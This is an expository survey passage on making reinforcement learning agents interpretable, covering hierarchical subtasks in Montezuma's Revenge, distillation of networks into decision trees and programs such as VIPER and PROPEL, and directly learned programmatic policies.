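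The agent with learned rules needed more than 0.3 million steps to get the key, longer than the other two methods, because it first practiced whatever it happened to find near the starting point. This practice helped later. For example, the agent had already learned to walk from the middle ladder to the right door, so it needed only a little more training to do so with the key.

These rules are easy to read but can mislead. The rule in the example lists the key's presence as a precondition for walking to the right ladder, although the agent can get there whether or not the key is present. The method records every fact that was true at the time and doesn't test which ones matter.

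### What a readable plan leaves out

Unlike clusters found in an ordinary DQN, a plan of this kind accurately describes which subtask the agent is attempting and which comes next, because the agent carries out the plan. The description is very coarse, though. Seven subtasks cover more than 200 actions, about 30 each, and a deep Q-network chooses every action. With the usual 84-by-84 input, a network of the design Lyu and colleagues used has about 1.7 million weights, more than twice as many as the original DQN for Breakout. The plan narrows each network's job, which should make the network easier to study, but it doesn't explain how the network does that job.

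The plan's second step, "lower right ladder to lower left ladder," specifies where the explorer starts and ends, but not how it gets past the skull, which is the hard part. The network may make the explorer jump when the skull comes close, or it may have learned a fixed sequence of moves that happens to work with the skull's usual timing. An experimenter could find out by shifting the skull just as the option begins. Lyu and colleagues report how often each subtask succeeded, which doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

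A subtask also keeps its name when the agent's behavior changes. The success rate of the option for going from the lower right ladder to a spot left of the skull reached 90 percent during training and then fell to 0. The researchers attribute the drop to the instability of DQN.

The choice of symbols limits what a plan can express. The planner's vocabulary includes a location beside the skull but not the skull's current position, so no plan can contain the step "wait for the skull to pass." If the agent does wait, the plan won't show it. And because people picked locations on or near the route, some of the plan's clarity comes from their knowledge of the game.

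Lyu and colleagues call interpretability "a qualitative metric" and support their claim with figures showing the subtasks and how the agent learned them. They did not test whether people who read the plan could predict the agent's behavior better than people who only watched it play. Readers could probably predict the agent's next destination, but I expect the plan to be much less useful for predicting the next joystick move.

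Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) are more cautious than the survey that calls hierarchical policies inherently understandable. They point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behavior. When the subtasks do mean something to people, as with "reach the stairs" for a robot, a person can follow and correct the agent's decisions at that level. Fixed subtasks can also reduce performance. A robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors may fail at a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle, while a policy free to choose every movement might open it.

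### Subgoals without names

Some hierarchical agents learn their own subtasks. In *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), the designer chooses only the number of subtasks, called options, and training on the game's reward determines what each option does and when it stops. With two options in Seaquest, one mostly moved the submarine up and the other moved it down. The researchers found this easy to interpret, but "up" and "down" don't explain the purpose of the movement, such as getting air.

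The length of these options also depends on a design choice. Training tends to shorten them, because an agent can play well by choosing single actions. To counter this, the researchers added a constant 0.01 to the estimated advantage of continuing with the current option, so an option continues even if switching would be slightly better. We therefore can't treat the points where options end as natural divisions in the game.

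*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a different design, in which a network called the Manager sets goals for another called the Worker. Each goal is a direction in the space of the agent's internal activity. The Worker gets an extra reward when that activity moves in the chosen direction over the next ten steps. Each goal defines this reward precisely, but it is a list of numbers that a person can't interpret.

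The researchers had to work out afterward what the goals meant. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, they searched for the later frame that best matched each goal's direction. A few frames came up repeatedly, and these were useful waypoints to the key. Two of them roughly matched the ladder and key goals that Kulkarni and colleagues had defined by hand. In Seaquest, the researchers held one goal fixed for a whole game and recorded where the submarine went. One such goal made it surface for air. This is better evidence than matching frames because the researchers set the goal themselves and observed its effect, although the Manager would normally change its goals much more often.

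Without hand-written knowledge, the agent needed almost 200 million training steps to solve the first room, compared with 1.5 million for symbolic deep reinforcement learning. The agent went on to several other rooms and scored up to 2,600 points, while the symbolic plan covered only one room.

### Subtasks from language models

Language models can now supply some of the names and subtasks that people used to write. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model to the system of Jin and colleagues. The model receives the symbolic states before and after an option and returns a label. In Montezuma's Revenge, it labeled the same trip act(RightLadder, MiddleLadder) whether or not the agent had the key, so the agent could reuse the policy.

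People still chose the five underlying facts. The language model also receives only the change in those facts, not the moves in between, so its label can describe the start and end of a subtask but not how the explorer gets past an obstacle.

The same system can turn an instruction into a training penalty. The researchers added a blue stone to the room and gave the instruction "Do not touch the stone." The language model identified the forbidden object, and the agent received a penalty whenever it touched the stone. A person can therefore influence the agent in ordinary language, but the agent broke the rule many times before it stopped doing so, after about 1.5 million training steps.

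In *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026), a language model proposes several sequences of subgoals, such as picking up a key and then opening a door. The researchers train an agent on each sequence and keep the one that earns the most reward, which may not be the one people find clearest. During play, a vision-language model compares the screen with the text of each subgoal to decide which is active. The label a viewer sees therefore comes from another opaque network and may be wrong.

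If a subtask has an exact definition, anyone can check whether its name applies. *Mind-Studio* (2026) divides the first part of Montezuma's Revenge into eight milestones, each with a short Python test that uses the positions of objects. "Reach ladder foot", for example, means that the explorer's bottom edge is within 8 pixels of the ladder's base. However, the designers chose the order in which the agent must complete the milestones, so that order doesn't reveal the agent's strategy.

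*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results on Atari. Its agent, AgentOWL, receives lists of objects instead of pixels, and a series of goals, each of which is to touch a particular object. When the agent can't reach a new goal, a language model picks a goal the agent has already mastered as an intermediate goal. The agent then trains a new option for getting from there to the target. Language models also write short programs that predict which goals will be met after each option, and the agent uses these predictions to decide what to try.

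In Montezuma's Revenge, AgentOWL mastered all 18 goals within a million steps, while DQN, hierarchical DQN and a third baseline each mastered 13. A goal counted as mastered if the agent succeeded in more than half of its last 100 attempts, whereas Lyu and colleagues required 90 percent. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked as well as the larger Gemini models. People had named the goals and ordered them by difficulty. After 5 million steps, the agent had mastered an average of 16.7 goals with a random order and 16.3 with an order proposed by a language model.

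To test which subtasks the agent needed, Piriyakulkij and colleagues erased what all the option networks had learned, kept the predictive programs, and trained the agent only to touch the key. Options for objects along the route to the key improved greatly, while options for objects elsewhere remained poor. This is good evidence that the agent used the named subtasks on the route, and it does not depend on anyone interpreting a video.

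Another experiment, in the detective game Private Eye, shows that an option's name can specify which object to touch without specifying where the agent has to start. The agent had mastered three goals from the usual starting point, but from a new one it reached them in only 2, 1 and 26 percent of attempts. With one more option, for traveling from the new starting point to the old one, it reached all three goals every time, using the original options without further training.

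## Can a trained network be copied into a decision tree or a program?

An agent with named subtasks still relies on a neural network for each joystick move. Researchers try to make those moves readable through distillation, which trains a simpler model to imitate the network. This model can be a decision tree, which selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state, or a short program made of conditions and formulas. A trained network is convenient to imitate because researchers can give it any state, as often as they like, and see which action it picks.

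### Why recordings of the network are not enough

A copy trained only on recordings of the network's play, with each state paired with the action the network chose, often fails. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain why in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The copy's own moves determine which states it meets next. If a Pong copy makes one small mistake, its paddle ends up somewhere the network would never have put it. The recordings contain no examples of that situation, so the copy is likely to make another mistake and drift further away.

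If the copy picks a wrong action in a fraction ε of the states that the network visits, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε. For example, a copy with ε = 0.001 that never recovers from its first mistake makes about 5 mistakes in 100 steps on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

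1. Record the network's play and train a first copy on it.
2. Let the copy play, and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up which action the network would choose in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new copy on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the researchers keep the copy that does best on fresh data. Its training examples now include situations caused by its own mistakes.

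The original DAgger experiments used other teachers. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the teacher was a person steering a kart around a track floating in space. Training on more of this person's laps didn't reduce the copy's falls, because the laps were very similar and included few examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the copy no longer fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A copy trained only on the planner's recordings never learned what to do right beside an obstacle, and often got stuck there. The DAgger copies also got stuck in early rounds, but they learned to get free from the planner's labels for those moments.

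DAgger limits the reward lost by using the copy instead of the original network to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate on all the collected states and u is the most reward that a single wrong move can lose. This bound grows with T instead of T². But if one mistake can lose all the reward from the rest of the game, u is proportional to T, and the bound grows with T² again.

### Giving more weight to critical moments

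Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed this problem with VIPER, a version of DAgger for decision trees. DAgger uses only the network's chosen action, but a DQN network also supplies Q-values, which show how much is at stake. VIPER gives each state a weight equal to the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

w(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

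If the two actions in a state have Q-values of 10 and 9.9, the state has a weight of 0.1. If they have Q-values of 10 and 0, the weight is 10, so a mistake there counts a hundred times as much.

In each round, VIPER draws a training set from the collected examples, picking each one with a probability proportional to its weight. CART, a standard algorithm, then builds the tree. It finds the question that best separates the examples by action, splits them by their answers, and repeats this on each part. Critical states appear more often in the training set, so CART uses more of the tree's questions on them.

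The weight can overstate how much a choice matters when there are more than two actions. With Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0, the weight is 10, although confusing the first two actions lowers the expected return by only 0.1. For agents without Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability. Probabilities of 99 and 1 percent give a weight of about 4.6, while 50 and 50 percent give 0. This weight measures how strongly the network prefers one action, which may differ from how much the choice affects the return.

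Bastani and colleagues use a simple corridor to show that a copy's agreement with the original policy can be a misleading measure of how well the copy performs. The agent starts in the middle. The best policy earns the full reward by walking left and taking a side exit just before the end. Reaching the far right end earns slightly less. A copy that always walks left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the side exit, but it misses that exit and earns nothing. Always walking right earns nearly the full reward, despite disagreeing with the best policy almost everywhere.

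For Atari Pong, the teacher was a DQN network that played from images and scored a perfect 21. After 80 rounds of 10 games each, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that also scored 21. The tree received eight numbers instead of an image: the ball's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the agent's own paddle. The researchers compared the smallest trees that reached a given score with and without the weights:

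| Pong score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (even with the opponent) | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees are still larger than they need to be. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that the trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

### What a proof about a tree covers

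Bastani and colleagues chose trees mainly because they are easier to verify than networks. Each leaf of a tree covers a region of states defined by a few simple inequalities, so a solver can check infinitely many states at once.

In Atari Pong, they verified only a local property called robustness, meaning how far the input numbers can change before the tree picks a different action. At five random states, this distance ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took less than three seconds. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of these states on a network trained for the comparison, and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Robustness doesn't show that an action is good, since a tree that never moves the paddle would be perfectly robust.

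The researchers could prove more about a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent, because they knew its exact rules of motion. They wanted to show that the 31-node tree never lets the ball past. To do this, it is enough to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because it will then keep returning.

The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added a check at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this situation, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. The original network did not fail in the same situation, so the copying had introduced the error. The proof covers only the repaired tree, and the network may have undiscovered failures.

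### Searching for a program

The trees described so far return a fixed action at each leaf. A program can also calculate an action, which is useful for tasks such as steering a car. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, tested such programs in the racing simulator TORCS, where a driver receives readings from 29 sensors and controls steering and acceleration.

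They first defined a domain-specific language, a small programming language that limits which programs a search may produce. It can read a sensor's current or past values, add up recent values, do arithmetic and choose between branches. This still allows far too many programs, so the researchers also wrote a sketch, a template with blanks for the search to fill in. Their sketch allows only programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard engineering device used in cruise control. A PID controller compares a sensor reading with a target and adds up three terms, based on the current error, the sum of recent errors and how fast the reading is changing. The search fills in the sensors, targets, multipliers and conditions for switching.

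The search itself, called neurally directed program search, relies on a trained network:

1. Train a network to drive, and record a lap.
2. Find several programs that act much like the network on this lap, and start with the one that earns the most reward.
3. List programs with a similar structure, favoring short ones, and tune their numbers. Keep the one whose outputs are closest to the network's.
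4. Drive a lap with this program, look up what the network would have done at each point, and add these examples to the collection.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes this as imitation learning through DAgger. The network helps because its output gives the search a target at every moment of the lap. The lap's total reward is harder to search with because it can change erratically when a program changes slightly.

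One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. Here, "position" is the car's distance from the center line and "rpm" is engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1:

```
if position is between −0.001 and 0.001:
    target = 0.44
otherwise:
    target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − rpm)
             + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors)
             + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm)
```

Suppose the engine speed is steady at 0.38. When the car is off center, the error is 0.02 and the acceleration is 0.079 + 0.001 + 0, or about 0.08. On the center line, the error is 0.06 and the acceleration is about 0.24. Position ranges from −1 to 1, so the car probably spends very little time within 0.001 of the center, and this difference has little effect. The last term matters more. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.37 to 0.38, this term contributes −0.49 and outweighs the other two. This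 simple arithmetic shows that the program mostly resists sudden changes in engine speed.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones it needed. These were the average lap times on two tracks, where "none" means that the search found no program able to finish within twelve hours:

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program, full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
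| Program without conditions | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07.09 | none |
| Program without labels on its own laps | none | none |
| Program without the sketch | none | none |

The program was 13 percent slower than the network on the easier track and 45 percent slower on the harder one. Without step 4, no program finished a lap, which agrees with what Ross and colleagues found in Super Tux Kart. But later methods can search without a network, as *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) does for factory scheduling. The sketch contains a lot of human knowledge, since it already specifies that a good driver switches between PID controllers.

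The program was better than the network in other respects. Its steering varied much less, and it completed laps on four tracks that neither had trained on, while the network crashed on all four.

### Improving the network and the program together

A program copied from a finished network is likely to inherit any faults the network has, and the network may rely on behavior that no short program can reproduce. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) presented a successor called PROPEL, which alternates between training the network and training the program.

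PROPEL starts with a program π and adds a small correction from a neural network f:

h(s) = π(s) + λf(s)

Here λ is a number below 1 that keeps the correction small. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves f while π stays fixed. PROPEL then projects the combined driver h back into the programming language by using DAgger to find the program that imitates h most closely. This program becomes the new π, and the cycle repeats. Because each correction is small, the next program has to change only a little. The network provides gradual improvements that are hard to find by editing code directly, and the projection keeps the result readable.

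The researchers tested PROPEL with both programs and trees, using 25 training runs per method. The table gives median lap times in seconds on three of the five tracks and, in parentheses, the share of runs that crashed.

| Driver | G-Track | Aalborg | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written starting program | 312.9 (0%) | 244.2 (0%) | 402.9 (0%) |
| Neural network | 78.8 (24%) | 101.1 (40%) | crash (92%) |
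| Program copied from the network | 108.3 (24%) | 163.3 (40%) | crash (92%) |
| VIPER tree | 83.6 (24%) | 110.6 (40%) | crash (92%) |
| PROPEL program | 93.7 (4%) | 147.3 (12%) | 256.6 (16%) |
| PROPEL tree | 78.3 (4%) | 109.8 (16%) | 236.0 (36%) |

The ordinary copies crashed exactly as often as the network on every track, as we would expect if a copy can't learn to drive from a teacher that crashes. PROPEL crashed much less often, but part of this advantage came from its hand-written starting program, which was very slow but never crashed. When the researchers started PROPEL from a trained network instead, it also failed on several tracks.

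PROPEL is useful for producing a readable driver. It explains no independently trained network, because the network f exists only to improve the program.

### From pixels to objects

TORCS supplies named sensor readings, whereas an Atari network receives only pixels. A tree could test whether one pixel is bright, but this would show only whether something is at that exact spot, so following a ball across the screen would take an enormous number of tests. With a list of objects as input, the tree can directly test whether the ball is above the paddle.

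The OCAtari software supplies such lists. Its memory-based method is about 50 times as fast as its color-based one, which matters because DAgger needs many rounds of play. The memory-based method is also more accurate than SPOC and SPACE, two neural object detectors of its time. Delfosse and colleagues measured how well each method matched the objects found by color, using a score that penalizes both missed and false detections. Across seven games, the memory-based method averaged 94 percent, SPOC 77 percent, and SPACE 31 percent.

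These lists don't come from the network. In Ms. Pac-Man, they include the ghosts even in frames where the ghosts blink out of view. A tree built on these lists therefore describes how to choose an action once the objects are known, but not how a network that plays from pixels would find them.

### Trees that people can edit

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) used OCAtari's lists to distill networks into short Python programs. Its method, INTERPRETER, is a form of DAgger with two changes to the trees.

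Ordinary trees compare one feature with a fixed number, such as "is the ball's height below 50?" To check whether the ball is above the paddle, such a tree needs many tests, one for each range of heights. INTERPRETER also allows tests on the difference between two features, so a single test on "paddle height minus ball height" is enough. Without these differences, no tree of the sizes tried came close to the networks' performance on the Atari games.

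However, the number of possible differences grows quickly. The Seaquest list has 172 features, which form 14,706 pairs. INTERPRETER therefore starts by removing features that never change, such as the horizontal position of a paddle that only moves up and down. This leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs in Seaquest.

With at most 64 nodes, the trees matched or beat their networks in six of eight Atari games, even with sticky actions. They failed in Tennis, where the player can be on either side of the net. Two 32-node trees, one for each side, did better than a single 64-node tree.

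These results also cast doubt on VIPER's weights. Kohler and colleagues found that weighted and unweighted trees of the same size played Atari Pong about equally well. They suggest as possible reasons that their networks didn't supply true Q-values, that their trees could use differences, and that they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. The large savings that Bastani and colleagues reported may therefore depend on the setup.

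One of the programs plays Pong with an average score of 15.5. In simplified form, with rescaled coordinates, it reads:

```
gap = paddle y − ball y

if gap ≤ −0.59:
    if ball x ≤ −0.61:      up
    else if gap ≤ −0.81:    down
    else:                   stay
else if ball x ≤ 0.05:
    if opponent y ≤ 0.25:   down
    else:                   up
else if ball x − ball y > −0.20 and gap > −0.43:  up
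else:                       stay
```

The agent's paddle is on the right, so the middle part applies when the ball is roughly in the opponent's half. In that part, the program chooses a direction based on the opponent's position. This rule is risky because it works only while the opponent keeps following the ball. Kohler and colleagues replaced "opponent y" with "ball y." The edited program played equally well in the normal game, and it no longer played worse in a variant where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Researchers had previously fixed this problem in networks by hiding the opponent and retraining.

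Kohler and colleagues also edited a Seaquest program that ignored the divers because shooting enemies earned more reward. They added one line at the top that sends the submarine up when a diver's position meets a certain condition. The program then rescued at least one diver in 98.5 percent of games, up from 18.6 percent. The edit required no training, but someone had to know that the program should rescue divers and notice that it was ignoring them.

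The rest of the Seaquest program is harder to understand. It has about a dozen questions, and one of them subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's height, which has no obvious meaning in the game. This difference may have separated the training examples well by coincidence, or the network may respond to some related pattern. The program also never checks the air supply.

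### Trees that are too large to read

Small trees work in fewer settings than the Atari results might suggest. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed trees with up to 1,024 leaves. In most environments, the trees performed about as well as their networks, but they did much worse on the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Walker2D. An earlier tree by Bastani and colleagues came close to a network on HalfCheetah, with a reward of 4,014 to the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes.

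*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports trees with about 1,800 questions per agent at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. The paper describes the most common questions as an audit trail, and 18 percent of them concern the distance to the nearest target. A person can trace any single decision through such a tree in at most 15 or 20 steps. But even the shallower tree has more than 1,800 possible endings, and a person who knows that many of its questions concern distance still doesn't know what the agent does at a given distance.

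Even VIPER's Pong tree has 384 questions. Kohler and colleagues argue that trees this large are explainable only in the sense that a computer can list the rules behind an action, since people can't work through them. Cutting the tree down helps only if the network's behavior is simple enough for a smaller tree to copy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree that approximates a network poorly also plays poorly.

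### When a copy plays well by a different rule

Most of these methods select the final copy at least partly by how well it plays. INTERPRETER keeps the tree that scores best in the game, and neurally directed program search stops when the reward no longer improves. But a copy with higher fidelity to the network can earn a lower score. In *ReShap*, one tree agreed with a LunarLander network in 78 percent of states but earned 45.6 percent of the network's reward, while *ReShap*'s logistic regression, a simpler kind of copy, agreed in 73 percent and earned 198.4 percent.

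VIPER's decision tree plays Pong perfectly, but it may follow a different rule from the DQN network it was copied from. The tree's eight input numbers don't include the opponent's paddle, while the network saw the whole screen. Other Pong networks could no longer catch the ball once researchers hid the opponent. If this network had the same weakness, the tree would play just as well without revealing it.

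The Pong program from INTERPRETER uses the opponent's position, but this doesn't show that the network it was copied from did. Kohler and colleagues cite a correlation of 99.9 percent between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent. In ordinary play, either position would predict the network's moves almost equally well, and CART picks whichever fits the examples slightly better. To find out which one the network uses, an experimenter would have to move the ball and the opponent separately and watch how the network responds.

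Even if a program agrees with the original on every recorded state, a reader may not be able to tell from it how the original makes decisions. Kohler and colleagues also distilled a known human rule for fertilizing corn, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertilizer after 39, 45 and 80 days. The resulting program chose exactly the same amounts, but none of its conditions tests the number of days alone, and one checks whether nitrogen minus biomass is below −930.64. An agriculture expert confirmed that the features it relied on most were sensible, but someone who read only the program would still have trouble discovering that the original rule follows a fixed schedule.

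Copies become even less reliable in situations outside the training examples. A tree returns an action for every state, including states that neither it nor the network has ever visited, and nothing in training makes the two agree there. DAgger adds the states that the copy reaches in ordinary play to the training examples, but not those that arise when the game changes. In TORCS, the program imitated the network well enough to finish laps on the training tracks. On four new tracks, the program finished and the network crashed, so predicting the network's driving from the program's would have failed on all four.

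Researchers could check for this by including altered games in the fidelity test. In Pong, they could freeze the opponent, shift the ball or hide a paddle, then compare the network's action with the copy's. A copy that still matched the network would be much better evidence of the network's rule than one that matched it only in ordinary play.

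## Can a readable policy be learned directly?

Researchers can avoid unfaithful copies by making a readable program the agent's only policy. But they then have no network to imitate when they search for a program that plays well, and reward guides this search much less than it guides network training.

A network learns because its expected reward changes smoothly with its weights. The training algorithm can calculate how a tiny change to each weight would affect the reward, then adjust all the weights at once. A Pong program, by contrast, might consist of the single line "if the ball is above row 50, move up; otherwise, move down." Positions are whole numbers, so replacing 50 with 50.001 changes none of the program's moves, and the slope of the reward is zero. Swapping "up" and "down" reverses every move, and no program lies halfway between the two versions. Hu and colleagues describe the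 space of programs as usually non-differentiable and highly discontinuous.

### Evolving programs

Evolution needs no gradient. Researchers start with random programs, let them play, discard the weakest and replace them with altered copies of the others. Kelly and Heywood (2017), in *Emergent Tangled Graph Representations for Atari Game Playing Agents*, evolved policies made of many small programs. Their agent chooses a move as follows:

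1. Ordinary code divides the screen into 42 by 32 tiles and gives each tile a number from 0 to 255 that encodes which of eight colors it contains.
2. Each program in a team calculates a single number, its bid, from a few of the tiles. The instructions are simple operations such as adding, dividing or taking a logarithm.
3. The agent takes the action attached to the program with the highest bid, such as "left and fire."
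4. A mutation can replace a program's action with a link to another team. If that program wins, the agent repeats the bidding in the other team.

Policies start as single teams and can grow into large networks of teams, called tangled program graphs. Kelly and Heywood tested them on the 20 games in which DQN had not reached human-level play. The evolved policies beat DQN in 15 of these games and a professional human tester in seven. Because these were DQN's weakest games, the results don't show that evolved programs are better at Atari in general.

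| Game | DQN | Human | Evolved policy | Teams | Instructions per decision | Share of tiles used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 26,300 | 37,800 | 47,233 | 4 | 123 | 11% |
| Frostbite | 328 | 4,335 | 8,144 | 21 | 382 | 28% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,311 | 15,693 | 5,156 | 111 | 1,036 | 83% |
| Seaquest | 5,286 | 20,182 | 1,368 | 22 | 392 | 37% |

Although these policies are tiny compared with DQN, which uses more than 800,000 weights for every decision by Kelly and Heywood's count, they are still hard to read. A person would have to follow about a thousand steps of arithmetic on color codes to explain one move in Ms. Pac-Man, and dividing one color code by another has no obvious meaning in the game. But the programs show exactly which inputs they use. The Battle Zone policy never reads 89 percent of the tiles, so nothing in those tiles can affect its moves, which a saliency map could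 suggest but not prove.

Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, evolved programs that people could sometimes read. Each program has 40 nodes, many of them unused. A node applies one function, such as an average or a comparison, to the pixels or to the results of other nodes. The program calculates a number for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. In each generation, the researchers made nine mutated copies of the best program so far and replaced it if a copy scored at least as well.

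In Kung-Fu Master, the evolved programs averaged 57,400 points, compared with 22,736 for the human tester and 40,835 for the best of the deep networks listed. One program alternates between a crouching punch and a sideways step, and in most cases it selects the punch based on just the average value of one color channel. Crouching avoids about half the bullets. One of the researchers tried the punch by hand, scored better than with normal play, and now uses no other attack. This is only an anecdote about one player, but it is stronger evidence of understanding than a person's opinion that an explanation seems clear.

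The programs averaged 24,708 points in Centipede, about twice the human score. An early one ignores the screen and always gives the command "down, left and fire," which takes the player to a corner that most enemies don't reach. Later programs dodge approaching enemies, but most then return to this strategy. The games used sticky actions, which disrupt memorized sequences but have no effect on an agent that always gives the same command.

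The method did much worse in Breakout, scoring 13.2 to the human's 31.8. Wilson and colleagues point out that they selected programs by whole-game score, so a simple strategy that works well on average can displace more complex ones before they become good. Evolution may therefore produce readable policies mainly in games that a simple trick can win. The Boxing program, which has to react to its opponent and traps it against the ropes, is harder to read.

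### Searching a learned space of programs

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, tried to make the space of programs smoother. They used Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid containing walls and markers. A Karel program has five actions: move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down. It can test whether the way ahead, to the left or to the right is clear, and whether the robot's square has a marker. It can also contain loops, which ordinary decision trees can't.

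The system, LEAPS, first learns from 50,000 randomly generated programs. One network compresses each program into a list of 256 numbers, and another turns the list back into a program. Training also gives similar lists to programs that make Karel behave in similar ways, so a small change to the numbers should produce a small change in behavior. To solve a task, LEAPS tries many lists, runs the resulting programs, and moves its search toward the lists whose programs earned the most reward.

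In the StairClimber task, Karel must climb a staircase to reach a marker. In plain words, one search ended with this program:

```
while there is no marker here:
    turn right
    move
while the way to the right is clear:
    turn left
    move
```

The first loop ends only when Karel reaches the marker, so it does all the climbing. On open ground, though, this loop would take Karel around a small square forever, so it must depend on what happens when Karel bumps into the stairs, which the program doesn't specify. A person would more likely write a loop that climbs each stair by turning left, moving, turning right and moving. Even a program this short can be hard to understand without detailed knowledge of the game's rules.

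Trivedi and colleagues also asked three people with programming experience to improve weak LEAPS programs. With up to five changes, the participants raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.92 in FourCorner, where Karel has to visit all four corners. However, the original program was mostly more than 20 right turns in a row. One participant added a pair of loops that make Karel walk along each side and put down a marker at the end, which is closer to writing a new program than to correcting the old one. The participants could also see the score of every version they tried, so they didn't have to rely on reading the program.

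A later paper, *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024), found that the learned space was unnecessary for these tasks. It used hill climbing on the programs themselves. The method makes 250 variants of a program, each by replacing a random part with random code. It moves to the best variant if that scores higher than the current program, and otherwise starts again with a new program. With up to a million trials, hill climbing solved all six of the original tasks. In a harder task called DoorKey, it scored 0.84 while LEAPS scored 0.50. Random edits changed Karel's behavior about as little as steps in the learned space did, and searching the programs directly was less likely to get stuck.

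Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, tried to reduce the number of trials. They treat writing a program as a game in which each move applies one rule of the language's grammar, and the reward is the finished program's score. They trained a decision transformer on the 50,000 LEAPS programs. This model predicts the next move from the earlier moves and the reward still to come. The table compares its scores and the number of different programs it examined with those of a new run of LEAPS. Scores in this comparison are on a scale up to 1.1, while the hill-climbing scores are on a scale up to 1.

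| Task | Hill climbing | LEAPS | Decision transformer | Programs examined by LEAPS | Programs examined by transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 298 | 49 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 295 | 63 |
| FourCorner | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 9,872 | 55 |
| TopOff | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 30,278 | 63 |
| Harvester | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 11,708 | 28 |
| CleanHouse | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 3,627 | 59 |

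The transformer matched or beat LEAPS in five of the six tasks after examining 28 to 63 programs per task, while LEAPS examined 295 to 30,278. These counts exclude the 50,000 programs that each method trained on. The transformer's training programs presumably had to be run and scored, because a decision transformer learns from examples labeled with their rewards. The transformer also fell well short of solving four of the tasks that hill climbing had solved with a larger budget. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) instead uses a language model to guide the search.

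### Making rules and trees trainable

Researchers can also change the policy so that gradients work. The usual approach is to replace "true" and "false" with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, did this with a system called NUDGE. One of their test games is GetOut, in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding an enemy. One of the rules reads, in plain words:

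*Go right if the agent does not have the key and the key is to its right.*

NUDGE starts from short rules like "jump if there is an enemy" and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the rules that best match a trained network's actions, so this step resembles distillation. It then gives each rule a weight and adjusts the weights using the game's reward.

As a simplified example, suppose the agent has no key and the statement "the key is to the right" has a truth value of 0.9. If the rule's weight is 0.5, it gives "right" a support of 0.45. Raising the weight to 0.6 increases the support to 0.54, which makes the agent slightly more likely to go right. Because the support changes smoothly with the weight, the training algorithm can calculate whether a larger weight would increase the reward. Once the agent picks up the key, the rule's first condition becomes false and the rule no longer supports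 going right, whatever its weight.

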